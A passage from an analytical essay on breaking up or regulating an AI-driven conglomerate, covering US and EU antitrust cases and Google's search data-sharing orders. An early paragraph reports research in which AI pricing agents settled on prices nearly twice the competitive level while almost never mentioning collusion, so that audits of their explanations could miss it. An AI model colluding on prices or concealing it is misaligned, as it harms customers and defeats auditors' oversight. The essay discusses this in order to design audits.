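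A similar delay could let competing successors keep some of the benefit of pooling data. If records lose half their value each year, a model trained on year-old records would still get half the benefit of fresh ones. Successors that don't compete, such as the lender and the delivery network, wouldn't need a delay for this reason, though privacy law might still limit what they share.

Pricing audits are harder. An auditor could put each successor's actual pricing agent in a simulated market, estimate the competitive price from the company's costs, and measure how far above it the agents' prices settle. Real markets are too complicated to have a single correct competitive price, so the result would be a range. The auditor could also cut one seller's price and see how the other agents respond. These tests would have to be repeated after every major update.

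Lee's results suggest that an auditor could easily miss the problem by relying on the agents' explanations or by looking only for retaliation. The GPT agents almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation, yet they charged almost twice the competitive price when they competed only with each other. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini agents lowered theirs only about a fifth of the time when a rival newly undercut them, but prices stayed high.

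The audit should also cover software that writes pricing rules for a human to approve. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) compared rules designed by people with rules designed by language models. The rules from one reasoning model, GLM-5, led to higher prices than those from any other group, human or AI.

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, so agents that learn on their own to keep prices high may not be breaking the law. The breakup order would have to set its own consequences, such as making a successor replace an agent that repeatedly fails the audit. The order would bind only the successors, so a rival shop using the same kind of agent could still keep its prices high.

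The order should raise the price of transitional services with each extension past the end date, to discourage successors from staying dependent. The supplier should keep the staff who run the service apart from those who plan its own products. The enforcer can track how much each successor still buys from the others. Within four years of the AT&T breakup, the regional companies relied much less on their old manufacturer. If the lender still bought nearly all its predictions from the assistant's company after four years, the separation would not be working.

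### More developers and AI safety

A breakup could make AI more dangerous if it creates more developers of advanced models. A developer that delays a release for safety testing may lose customers to those that don't, and each additional rival makes it more likely that at least one won't wait. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a voluntary pause, independently of the others. The chance that four developers all keep to it is 66 per cent. If the example firm were one of the four and a court split its model business into three, there would be six developers, and the chance would fall to 53 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent, and if one developer broke a pause, others would probably follow.

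Keeping the firm whole also has dangers. It could pause without asking anyone, but it could also refuse to pause, and a government that depended on it would have few alternatives. A fault in the shared model could affect shopping, lending and deliveries at the same time. Successors with separately trained models would be less likely to fail together.

Competition law makes it risky for independent developers to coordinate, as a lawsuit in September 2026 showed. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that a joint slowdown illegally gives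 subscribers less for their money, but accept that each company may slow down on its own.

The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had already written that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. The case for an exemption is that no company can safely slow down alone. A July statement signed by senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Without legal protection, fear of lawsuits could stop companies from discussing a pause.

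The argument against the exemption is that the companies requesting it would profit from weaker competition. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter when a company asks about planned conduct. One expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, given an earlier Supreme Court ruling. A third preferred regulation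 in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

Guidance seems sufficient for sharing test methods, security flaws and accident reports, because sharing these need not restrict competition. A joint slowdown is a harder case because it limits what customers can buy. A public rule for every developer would avoid the need for a private agreement. It could work with six developers as well as with four, though inspectors would have more companies to check. The breakup order could let successors exchange specified safety information through an outside body, without discussing prices or commercial plans.

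The strength of the safety objection depends on how the enforcer splits the conglomerate. Separating the lender from the shop adds no developer of advanced models if the lender takes only a small credit model with it. Creating three companies that can each train a successor to the shared model does add developers, so the enforcer should choose that split only if public safety rules already bind all three.

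## Persuading a court to order a breakup

In the United States, an enforcer that knows where to divide a firm still usually needs a federal judge to order the breakup. The judge will want proof that the firm broke the law, that its illegal conduct created or preserved its market power, and that a milder order would not restore competition. The government has so far lost all three of its attempts to prove this against major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

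### The Microsoft appeal

In June 2000, a federal judge ordered Microsoft split in two, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the order aside a year later, before it had taken effect. The appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, mainly by obstructing the distribution of a rival web browser. But it rejected other parts of the case, and it faulted the judge for holding no hearing on remedies and barely explaining why he chose a breakup.

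The ruling still matters because it set two standards of causation. The court could find Microsoft liable if its conduct seemed capable of helping to preserve a monopoly, since nobody can know how the market would have developed otherwise. It required a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and Microsoft's market power before ordering a breakup. Without that, a judge should only forbid the conduct.

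The higher standard protects whatever part of its monopoly a firm earned, and it makes sense to be more careful with an order that is hard to reverse. But the standard also favours a firm that eliminates its rivals early, because they leave less evidence of what they would have become.

The court also doubted that a judge could easily divide a company that had grown mostly from within. Most court-ordered divestitures had undone mergers or other combinations of separate firms, and the court cited United Shoe, which had a single factory, as an example of a company that was hard to divide. The example firm would surely argue that its shared model makes it hard to divide too. The government dropped its request for a breakup a few months later and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

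### Chrome and the search monopoly

In 2024 a court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks for exclusive default placement. Antitrust enforcers asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, which sends users to Google by default and accounts for about 20 per cent of American searches.

In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) refused to order Google to sell Chrome. The enforcers had never alleged that Chrome's default setting was itself illegal, or shown that milder orders would fail without a sale. He accepted that Google's exclusive contracts had contributed significantly to its monopoly, but so had better search results, steady innovation and a trusted brand. After two trials, he could not find that enough of Google's dominance came from the illegal contracts.

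Mehta also thought a sale of Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome has never been a separate business. It relies on Google's systems to sign users in, store their data, block dangerous sites and translate pages, and he was very sceptical that a buyer could replace all this without making the browser worse.

Mehta demanded much less proof for the remedies he did order. Google argued that the enforcers had to calculate how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts. He found no legal authority that required such precision, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Evidence that is too weak to justify a breakup can therefore still justify a data-sharing remedy.

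As a fallback, the enforcers proposed making Google sell its Android operating system if competition had not substantially increased after five years. Google could have avoided the sale by showing that owning Android had not contributed much to the lack of competition. Mehta rejected this too, because nobody had alleged that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition in the search markets.

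### Meta's purchases

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta looked better suited to a breakup because it challenged two acquisitions, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It failed before the court considered remedies. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Proving an earlier monopoly would not have been enough, because the commission had sued under a law that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules.

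The commission defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube, but Boasberg thought both competed with Meta. In its answer to the commission's appeal, Meta puts posts by friends at less than 15 per cent of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5 per cent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Some of the delay was avoidable, since the commission did not sue until eight years after the Instagram purchase. The trial and ruling took another five years.

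Having to prove monopoly power would be a serious obstacle in a case against a conglomerate. American law requires that power to be in a particular market, and being large in several markets does not give a firm a monopoly in any of them. If the example firm had a quarter of each of its markets (lending, online shopping and deliveries), an enforcer would probably have no monopoly case, even if pooled data gave the firm an advantage in all three.

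### Google's ad exchange

When somebody opens a web page, the publisher's ad server chooses which advertisement to show, often after an exchange has run an auction for the space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The enforcers asked the court to make Google sell AdX, publish DFP's auction code and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP later.

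On 2 September 2026 she refused all three, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* reports. AdX must instead send its real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both products must work with Prebid, an open-source tool for running auctions. The court unsealed her opinion two weeks later. In it, she described divestiture as "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (2026) sets out the judge's reasons and criticizes most of them.

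One obstacle was the complexity of the separation. In its brief, Google (2025) argued that AdX depended on more than 100 million lines of code in Google's private infrastructure and that moving it out would take at least five years. Google had needed seven years to move DoubleClick, the business from which DFP came, onto its own systems. According to Google, the enforcers' main technical expert spent 15 hours reading source code and offered no opinion on how long a separation would take, while another expert gave a timetable without looking at any of the code. Google had an incentive to make the job look hard. But if its description of the experts is fair, the enforcers gave the judge little evidence against its estimate, the weakness that Kshirsagar blamed on enforcers' failure to hire engineers.

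Brinkema also counted the lack of a buyer against the enforcers. Three companies had testified that they might be interested, but none would commit. Google argued that large technology companies would raise competition problems, that smaller ones could not afford AdX, and that private equity firms would not accept the uncertainty. Montoya replies that no serious bidder commits before inspecting what it is buying. She is right, and a court that requires a committed buyer before ordering a sale will almost never order one. A spin-off would avoid this problem because it needs no buyer, but it would still require the technical work.

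Brinkema agreed with Google that courts don't order divestiture for tying. Google cited International Salt, which had to offer its machines on non-discriminatory terms, and Kodak, which had to sell spare parts at reasonable prices. This seems a weaker reason than the others, because she had found two illegal monopolies as well as tying.

The dispute over whether milder orders would work was mostly about whether Google could be trusted to comply. Google notes in its brief that the enforcers' own economist agreed, when the judge questioned him, that well-designed and well-enforced conduct rules would make divestiture unnecessary. Montoya points to evidence that Google invented a new tactic whenever it gave up an old one, and that it had broken orders from foreign authorities. Google disputes this, and says that no sanction for breaching its French settlement has ever been made public. Brinkema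 answered that courts do not impose structural remedies to be certain that a firm has no incentive to break the law again. Yet removing that incentive is the main economic argument for breakups, so an enforcer who relies on it will need evidence that a specific rule would fail.

Finally, Brinkema wrote that a long effort to dismantle the business could be overtaken by "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI", although she accepted that AI had so far changed advertising technology less than search. Montoya thinks events have already contradicted similar reasoning by Mehta. Mehta's own findings were mixed. Searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, but AI summaries had increased Google's American searches by 1.5 to 2 per cent. This kind of argument is hard to rebut because it concerns events that haven't happened yet. It should be weaker for the example firm,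 which would be using AI more thoroughly than its rivals, but the firm could still point out that open-weight models are only months behind.

Other critics doubt that the order will change much. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Macpherson (2026) expects Google's control of the market to continue. Jason Kint, who heads a publishers' trade group, argues that data from the auctions was more valuable than the advertising revenue, according to *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (Rijo, 2026). Montoya calls the conduct rules a good first step but regrets that they last six years instead of the fifteen the enforcers wanted.

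### Appeals and delay

| Case | Filed | Ruling that refused a breakup | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | Both sides have appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission has appealed |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | Appeals possible from both sides |
| Amazon | September 2023 | | Trial still to come |
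| Apple | March 2024 | | Trial still to come |

Both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want to keep that finding and reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that without a reversal, Google can buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Winning on this point would stop the payments but would not separate Chrome from Google.

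Google is telling the trial court that the enforcers' demands go beyond the remedies the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Conduct rules may be easier to obtain than a breakup, but they don't end the litigation.

In the advertising case, the Justice Department has praised the conduct rules but left room to appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Publishers suing Google for damages in New York are trying to stop it from using its own appeal to delay their trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

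Delays like these especially weaken a case about data. The search case took almost five years to reach a remedy. If records lose half their value each year, those a firm held when the enforcers sued would by then keep only about 3 per cent of their value, and the firm would have replaced its model many times. The enforcer should therefore aim its case at the practices that keep new records coming in.

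### European rules

Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can order a structural remedy if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the firm more. According to the regulation's preamble, changing a firm's structure is proportionate only where the structure itself creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement. This test makes the firm's incentives relevant in a way they were not for Brinkema.

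The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 in its own case about the company's advertising technology. Its preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would end the conflicts of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). That view does not bind it, and by mid-October 2026 it had still not decided on remedies. The American ruling also gives Google a working alternative to a sale that it can offer the Commission.

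Article 18 of the Digital Markets Act, the European law on the largest platforms, provides another route to a breakup. If the Commission has issued at least three non-compliance decisions against a platform within eight years, and the platform has kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose any structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary. The act also bars these platforms from combining personal data from their main services with data from their other businesses unless users consent.

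For the example firm, this could make the pooling itself the offence, so the enforcer would not have to argue about what caused the firm's market power. But the act covers services such as virtual assistants and online marketplaces, not lenders or delivery networks, so it would cover the firm only if its assistant or shop qualified. The firm could also make the pooling lawful by getting proper consent.

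### If the firm has broken no law

If the example firm built all four divisions itself, pooled their data with its customers' consent and never excluded anyone, an American court would have no violation to remedy. The Supreme Court held in *Trinko* that merely possessing monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is not illegal.

A violation would not necessarily expose the whole firm to a breakup either. Suppose the assistant illegally hid rival shops and, to take the assumption most favourable to the enforcer, that the firm would otherwise have had no shop records. The enforcer can estimate how much of the lender's lead comes from the illegal conduct by running the withheld-data test with only the shop's records removed. In the earlier example, that cut the number of defaulters the lender caught from 80 to 77 in every 100, while its nearest rival caught 68. The illegal conduct therefore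 explains 3 points of the 12-point lead, or 25 per cent. Pooling as a whole explains 10 points, but the firm would have held the assistant's and the delivery network's records lawfully in any case. No court has set a threshold, but after the Chrome ruling a quarter looks too small to justify separating the lender. The enforcer would have a much better case for separating the assistant from the shop, where the violation took place.

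Its position would also improve if the firm had bought the lender. Merger law bars purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and the Supreme Court has called divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure" in that setting. In 1967 it upheld an order requiring Procter & Gamble, which sold detergents, to give up the bleach maker Clorox. The two had not competed, but Procter & Gamble might have entered the bleach market itself, and its advertising power could discourage other entrants. Pooled data might deter entry in much the same way. But American courts have since become more sceptical of such cases.

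Without a court order, a breakup would need legislation. Congress has ordered structural change before, as in the 1935 law on utility holding companies. In 2024 it required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, though on grounds of national security, not competition. A 2021 bill would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest, but it passed only a House committee and never became law. Its conflict-of-interest rule would have fitted the assistant and the shop better than the lender.

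British law is more flexible. Britain's competition authority broke up BAA after a market investigation, which requires evidence that competition is working badly but no finding that anybody broke the law. Germany gave its authority a similar power in 2023. A law like this would suit the example firm better than a general ban on conglomerates, because the authority would have to show that the particular separation was worthwhile.

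The main objection is that firms would invest less in better products if success could lead to a breakup. That harm is real, and is a reason to require strong evidence and a right of appeal. Neither kind of law guarantees a quick breakup. The Supreme Court did not uphold the breakup provisions of the 1935 law until 1946, and BAA's appeals helped delay its last airport sale until 2013.

### What to have ready at the remedy stage

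The failed cases suggest what an American enforcer should prepare before it asks a judge to break up a firm like this one:

1. A finding of liability that covers the asset it wants to separate. The enforcers asked for Chrome and Android without having alleged that Google's ownership of either was illegal, and by the remedy stage it was too late.
2. An estimate of how much of the firm's lead comes from the illegal conduct. This takes a separate run of the withheld-data test that removes only what the firm gained illegally.
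3. Evidence that a particular milder order would fail, such as earlier breaches by the firm or a demonstration that a monitor could not detect favouritism inside the shared model. General distrust will not be enough.
4. A map of everything each division takes from the rest of the firm, drawn up by engineers with months of access to the code. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave Google 180 days after the judgment to identify what AdX depended on. By then the judge would already have had to decide whether the sale was feasible.
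5. A buyer whose offer depends only on inspection and a court order, or a plan for a spin-off. The same proposal required a buyer that was independent of Google and able to compete, which is a sensible minimum.
6. A list of assets that will still make sense in several years. The proposal covered source code, contracts, customer records, past bids and whatever else AdX needed to operate as it existed on the day of the judgment. For a model that the firm keeps retraining, the list should include later versions and the data and tools that produce them.
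7. A timetable, with somebody to settle disputes and penalties for delay. The Justice Department allowed about 15 months from judgment to the completed sale, and wanted the power to seek fines if the whole transition took more than five years.
8. Current evidence on whether AI is eroding the firm's position, using customers' behaviour instead of forecasts.
9. An early request that the firm keep its divisions separable while the case continues. Without one, the firm could spend five years merging their systems and then tell the judge, truthfully, that nobody can pull them apart.

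## Ordering the firm to share its data

An enforcer that cannot get a breakup may still get an order to share data, which requires less proof and keeps the firm intact. Google is now under two such orders, one American and one European. Both took years to design because shared data can be worthless if the details are wrong. Someone has to decide who may have the data, which fields it includes, how fresh it is, how to protect the people it describes, what it costs, how long access lasts and who checks compliance.

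### Two orders against Google

The American order comes from the search case in which Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He gives his reasons for the order's detailed terms in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google's illegal contracts brought it far more searches than its rivals had, and it used the records of those searches to improve its results. Mehta treats that scale as a gain from breaking the law and reasons that a remedy should take it away.

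The European Commission did not have to find that Google had broken the law before ordering it to share data. The Digital Markets Act already requires Google to give rival search engines its search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. On 16 July 2026, in case DMA.100209, the Commission specified how Google must do this. The decision is binding but carries no fine.

| Choice | American judgment | European decision |
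|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Competitors with a plan to compete, adequate security and no national security risk | Search engines with 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years' operation there or, if newer, over €50 million in capital |
| AI chatbots | Yes, if answering a wide range of questions is a main function | Yes, if they search the web |
| Data | Index data, once, and records of how people use search results | Searches, results shown, their positions, clicks and viewing times |
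| Advertising | Excluded | Shows where adverts appeared and how users reacted, but not the adverts' web addresses |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Checks | Yearly recertification by the enforcers, advised by a technical committee | Independent audits before access, within six months and then yearly |

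A rival can use the index data to see which web pages Google knows about. A single disclosure gives a small search engine a better list of pages to visit, but the search engine has to keep that list up to date itself. The records of what people searched for and clicked on help the search engine decide which pages to show. Mehta left out advertising data because the enforcers had not shown how sharing it would increase competition in search advertising.

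Google tried to exclude AI products from both orders, or at least to limit their place in them. In Europe it argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission answered that a chatbot that looks things up combines a language model, which writes the answer, with a search component, which crawls, indexes and ranks pages much as any search engine does. The search component needs the same data as a search engine, so chatbot developers may use Google's records to improve how their products search, but not to train the language model.

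A loose eligibility rule would let somebody set up a sham search engine to get the data, while a strict one would exclude the newcomers that need it most. Google wanted the minimum set above 50,000 users. The Commission refused, but conceded that some genuine newcomers would still not qualify.

Neither order had helped a rival by the autumn of 2026. In May, MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that Mehta had declined to suspend the American remedies during Google's appeal, because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. In Europe, sharing is due to start in January 2027 (the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*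 (2026)). Google challenged the decision in court on 29 September and asked for it to be suspended in the meantime (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)).

### Why Google's first dataset failed

Google had been offering European rivals a dataset since March 2024. By the time of the decision, the dataset had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

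The main problem was the privacy filter. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. By Google's figures, this removed 90 to 100 per cent of distinct searches and 30 to 40 per cent of total search volume. An outside estimate cited by PPC Land put the losses at over 99 per cent of distinct searches and about 42 per cent of volume. The share of volume lost was much smaller because a few popular searches account for much of the traffic. The filter removed nearly all the rare searches, which are where a small engine most needs help.

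The data was also old. Google released each quarter's records three months after the quarter ended, so they were on average 4.5 months old on arrival. If, for illustration, search records lost half their value every month, a record that old would keep about 4 per cent of its value. Under the new rules a record can arrive after seven days, when it would keep 85 per cent. Many search records lose value far more slowly, but a rival could hardly use the old dataset to learn about last week's news.

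The data Google sold contained totals instead of individual records and didn't show how long people looked at a page. Google charged companies with under €500 million in European search revenue about €3.3 million for each full quarterly dataset, or about €13 million a year. The smallest companies paid half that rate. Google also excluded chatbots.

An enforcer could easily have mistaken this for compliance, because the dataset existed and had about 30 billion rows a quarter, and rivals could buy it. The better test is whether rivals take the data and use it to improve. This is also why a firm should have to offer samples before anybody pays, as the European decision requires.

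The new dataset contains far more. It follows a principle of parity, under which Google should share the kinds of user data that it uses to improve its own search engine, apart from what anonymisation removes. That includes data on advertising. The decision illustrates why with the search "odm", which can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70 per cent of users click on a hockey advert, 10 per cent on an ordinary hockey link and 20 per cent on an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival that saw only the clicks on ordinary links would think two-thirds of users wanted manufacturers. Under the new rules, the rival won't learn what the advert was for, but it will know that most users clicked on one and that the remaining clicks are therefore a poor guide to what users wanted.

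### The replacement for the privacy filter

Damien Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, explains the method that replaces Google's. He is a privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to help design it, though not to write about it. The method has five steps:

1. Google removes names, account details, exact times and anything else that could link one person's searches. What remains is a heap of separate searches instead of a history for each user.
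2. Software breaks each search into parts, such as a full name, an address, a phone number or a single word. If fewer than 50 people have used any one part in about the past year, Google drops the whole search. This gets rid of passwords and parcel numbers, along with many harmless typing errors.
3. Google drops the longest 5 per cent of searches in each language. For English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. Very long searches are often private text that somebody has pasted by accident.
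4. Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the device with a broad type. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it drops the search.
5. Google links up to three searches in a row when the user was plainly refining the same one, for example by adding a word to it. The last search usually reveals everything the earlier ones did, so linking them adds little risk.

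The second step explains most of the improvement. Google's old filter counted people who had typed the whole search, while the new one counts people who have used each part of it. Perhaps nobody else has typed "quiet vegan bakery with parking in Ghent", but thousands of people have used each of those words, so the new filter keeps the search. The new threshold removes 10 to 20 per cent of distinct searches.

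Some people could still be identified after these steps. Desfontaines says the steps need only make identification unlikely when somebody looks for a particular person's searches, picks a search at random and tries to find who made it, or tries to identify many people by simple means. Contracts have to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, may not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone, and must delete it after 13 months. They lose access if they break the rules.

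The law requires the shared data to hide only the identity of the person searching. If Alice looks up Bob, the data must hide Alice, but it can still show that somebody searched for Bob. Bob's name remains personal data, so the recipient has to handle it under ordinary privacy law.

### Whether the anonymisation is good enough

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* objects that the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies. During the proceedings, Google argued more specifically that common words that are harmless alone can identify somebody in combination. It said the recipients are well placed to match the data to individuals because they are search engines with their own records of many of the same people. It added that neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect secret matching.

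Google also told journalists that its security team had linked searches in the draft scheme to named people in under two hours. The Commission replied that 10 to 15 engineers had worked on the tests for at least two months, with more computing power than a recipient would realistically use, and had presented hand-picked cases. A few identifiable records don't show that an attacker could find a chosen person. But some of Google's tests did expose weaknesses, and the Commission responded by enlarging the regions, raising the minimum group size to 1,000 users and removing adverts' addresses.

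The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could work out which searches came from the same user. In a group of 1,000 searches, the chance of correctly grouping searches on a similar topic was as low as 10 per cent. For unrelated searches, it was close to the chance of guessing correctly. Unrelated searches matter most because together they can form a profile of a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs that kept each user's searches together, and people could be identified from them.

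But the experts' report first gave the success rate for very similar searches, in groups of 5,000, as 20 per cent, when the correct figure was about 50 per cent. The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't affect its findings. That is probably right for a run of searches about the same recipe, but linking a run of searches about the same illness could show how somebody's condition was developing.

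All the tests came from one side or the other. Google has an interest in a filter that removes a lot, and it confirmed that it had paid several respondents to the public consultation. Desfontaines helped design the scheme he defends. On the published evidence, the method makes mass identification difficult, but it relies on contracts to stop a determined recipient, and audits catch careless companies more easily than secretive ones. The Commission plans to review the measures every two years, but it would be more useful to have independent researchers attack the finished dataset before the first recipient gets it.

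### Price, duration and supervision

Google wanted to charge what the data was worth. There is no good way to establish that value because almost nobody sells anything comparable. Google's internal estimates ranged from a low figure, which the Commission has withheld, to $20–25 billion.

The Commission chose cost instead. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the formula. Recipients pay for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital this takes. They don't pay for collecting it, because Google collects it anyway to run its own search engine. If preparing the data costs F for everybody together and supplying one recipient costs v, each of n recipients pays roughly

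F/n + v

If the shared cost F were €12 million and the cost per recipient v were €1 million, four recipients would pay €4 million each, but a single recipient would pay €13 million. A cost-based price can therefore be too high if few companies take part, and the firm has some reason to discourage the first ones from joining. The Commission limits this problem by setting each recipient's share of the initial common costs in advance, based on the expected number of recipients, so that those who join later pay the same share. Google can add a margin for very large recipients, or if it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it.

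The five-year limit is meant to make rivals build something of their own while they have access. It may be too short if users generate the data that matters, because a rival that is still small after five years will again have too few users to generate enough data. The Commission can reopen the limit. For the example firm, an enforcer could end access when a rival reaches a certain size instead of on a set date, although some rivals might then prefer to stay just below that size.

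Supervision takes a lot of work. In March 2025 the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data to test the filter. The Commission got usable access in July, found inconsistencies and received a new dataset in September. The final decision covers one type of data from one product and is more than 300 pages long. The example firm has four divisions and more varied records.

### What Google's data would do for a rival

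A well-designed order could still have little effect if data isn't what holds rivals back. The economist Hunt Allcott and four co-authors tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025, revised in January 2026), a field experiment with American users of desktop computers. They assigned Google users at random to different treatments:

- Some had to make an active choice between search engines. This raised Bing's market share by only about one percentage point.
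- Some received an offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, about a third wanted to keep using it afterwards, and on average they thought better of it than before.
- Some had their default changed from Google to Bing. Many never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention to which engine they used.

People who take money to try Bing may be more open to it than others, so a third is probably too high for Google users in general. But the results suggest that many people stay with Google because they have never really tried anything else, and giving Bing more data would not change that.

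The researchers then used Bing's records to estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a rough measure of how often people find a result worth clicking on, from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. That is an improvement of about a twentieth, which few users would notice.

Bing is the strongest of Google's traditional rivals, though, and a smaller one could benefit much more. Suppose avoidable error shrinks at the rate 1/√N, as statistical theory predicted for Amazon's forecasts, and N is the Commission's figure for worldwide market share, about 90 for Google and 5 for Bing. Adding Google's data to Bing's would cut this error from 0.45 to 0.10. For an engine a hundredth of Bing's size, the error would fall from 4.5 to 0.1, a reduction nearly 13 times as large as Bing's. The formula exaggerates the error of very small engines, because error has an upper limit, but the direction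 fits what Klein and colleagues found at Cliqz. But many small engines get at least some of their results from Bing or Google and lack the systems to make full use of billions of search records. The largest gains are therefore likely at medium-sized rivals that already rank their own results.

The click-through estimate is a poor guide to AI assistants, because they often answer without anybody clicking on a link. A better measure would be whether an assistant finds the right source. Users also tend to ask assistants long questions, and the European filter drops the longest searches. The data may still help, because assistants commonly turn a long question into several short searches. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on assistants with and without Google's data.

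### Free-riding and the incentive to collect

Economic theory gives data-sharing a stronger justification than the Bing estimate does. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of two competing firms, from *Competing with Big Data* (2021), starts from the cost advantage of having more user data. If c(D) is the cost of a given improvement for a firm with data D, the larger firm's advantage is

c(D₂) − c(D₁)

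where D₁ is the larger firm's data and D₂ the smaller one's. This advantage wins it more users and so more data, until the market tips to one firm and neither has much reason to innovate. If both can use all the data, D₁ + D₂, the difference disappears, and having had more users last year no longer makes this year's improvements cheaper.

Their model also covers connected markets, where a firm that dominates one market can take over a second if its data is useful there, and then a third. The example firm fits this well because the shop's records make it cheaper for the lender to improve its credit decisions. Rival lenders therefore probably need the shop's records more than they need the lender's.

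Jones and Tonetti also favour wider use of data, because it is non-rival. They find that giving customers the rights to their own data comes close to the best outcome, since customers would sell it widely while withholding what they wanted to keep private. But they assume that customers understand exactly what they are selling, and many real customers click "accept" without understanding the terms.

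The usual objection is that firms will collect less data if they have to share it. This is a bigger problem when the data is expensive to collect. Suppose a new set of records costs £10 million a year to collect, adds £8 million to the value of the firm's product, and wins another £5 million of business from rivals that lack the records. The firm will collect the records if it can keep them to itself, but not if sharing wipes out the £5 million. If the records are instead a by-product of the firm's ordinary business and cost only £1 million to store, it will keep collecting them either way. A data-sharing remedy should therefore cover by-products and leave out surveys, purchased data and anything else the firm paid a lot for.

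Delaying the sharing can preserve some incentive in the cases in between. If records lose half their value each year, a six-month delay leaves the firm with exclusive use of about 29 per cent of their value.

Sharing data could also encourage free-riding. Google argued that rivals could use detailed records of its rankings to copy its results instead of building their own search technology. The European decision doesn't require Google to share its algorithms, and it bars recipients from systematically reproducing Google's results. The seven-day delay also makes copying less attractive. Some imitation is inevitable because the data shows which results satisfied people. That seems more acceptable the more the information came from users rather than from Google's engineers.

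### What open banking adds

Open banking shares one customer's records at a time, with her identity attached and at her request, whereas the orders to Google share records in bulk with identities removed. In 2017 Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let customers send their account data to other companies through a standard connection. It also made the banks pay for a body to write the technical standards. Five of the nine missed the January 2018 deadline, but more than ten million people and small businesses were using open banking by 2024.

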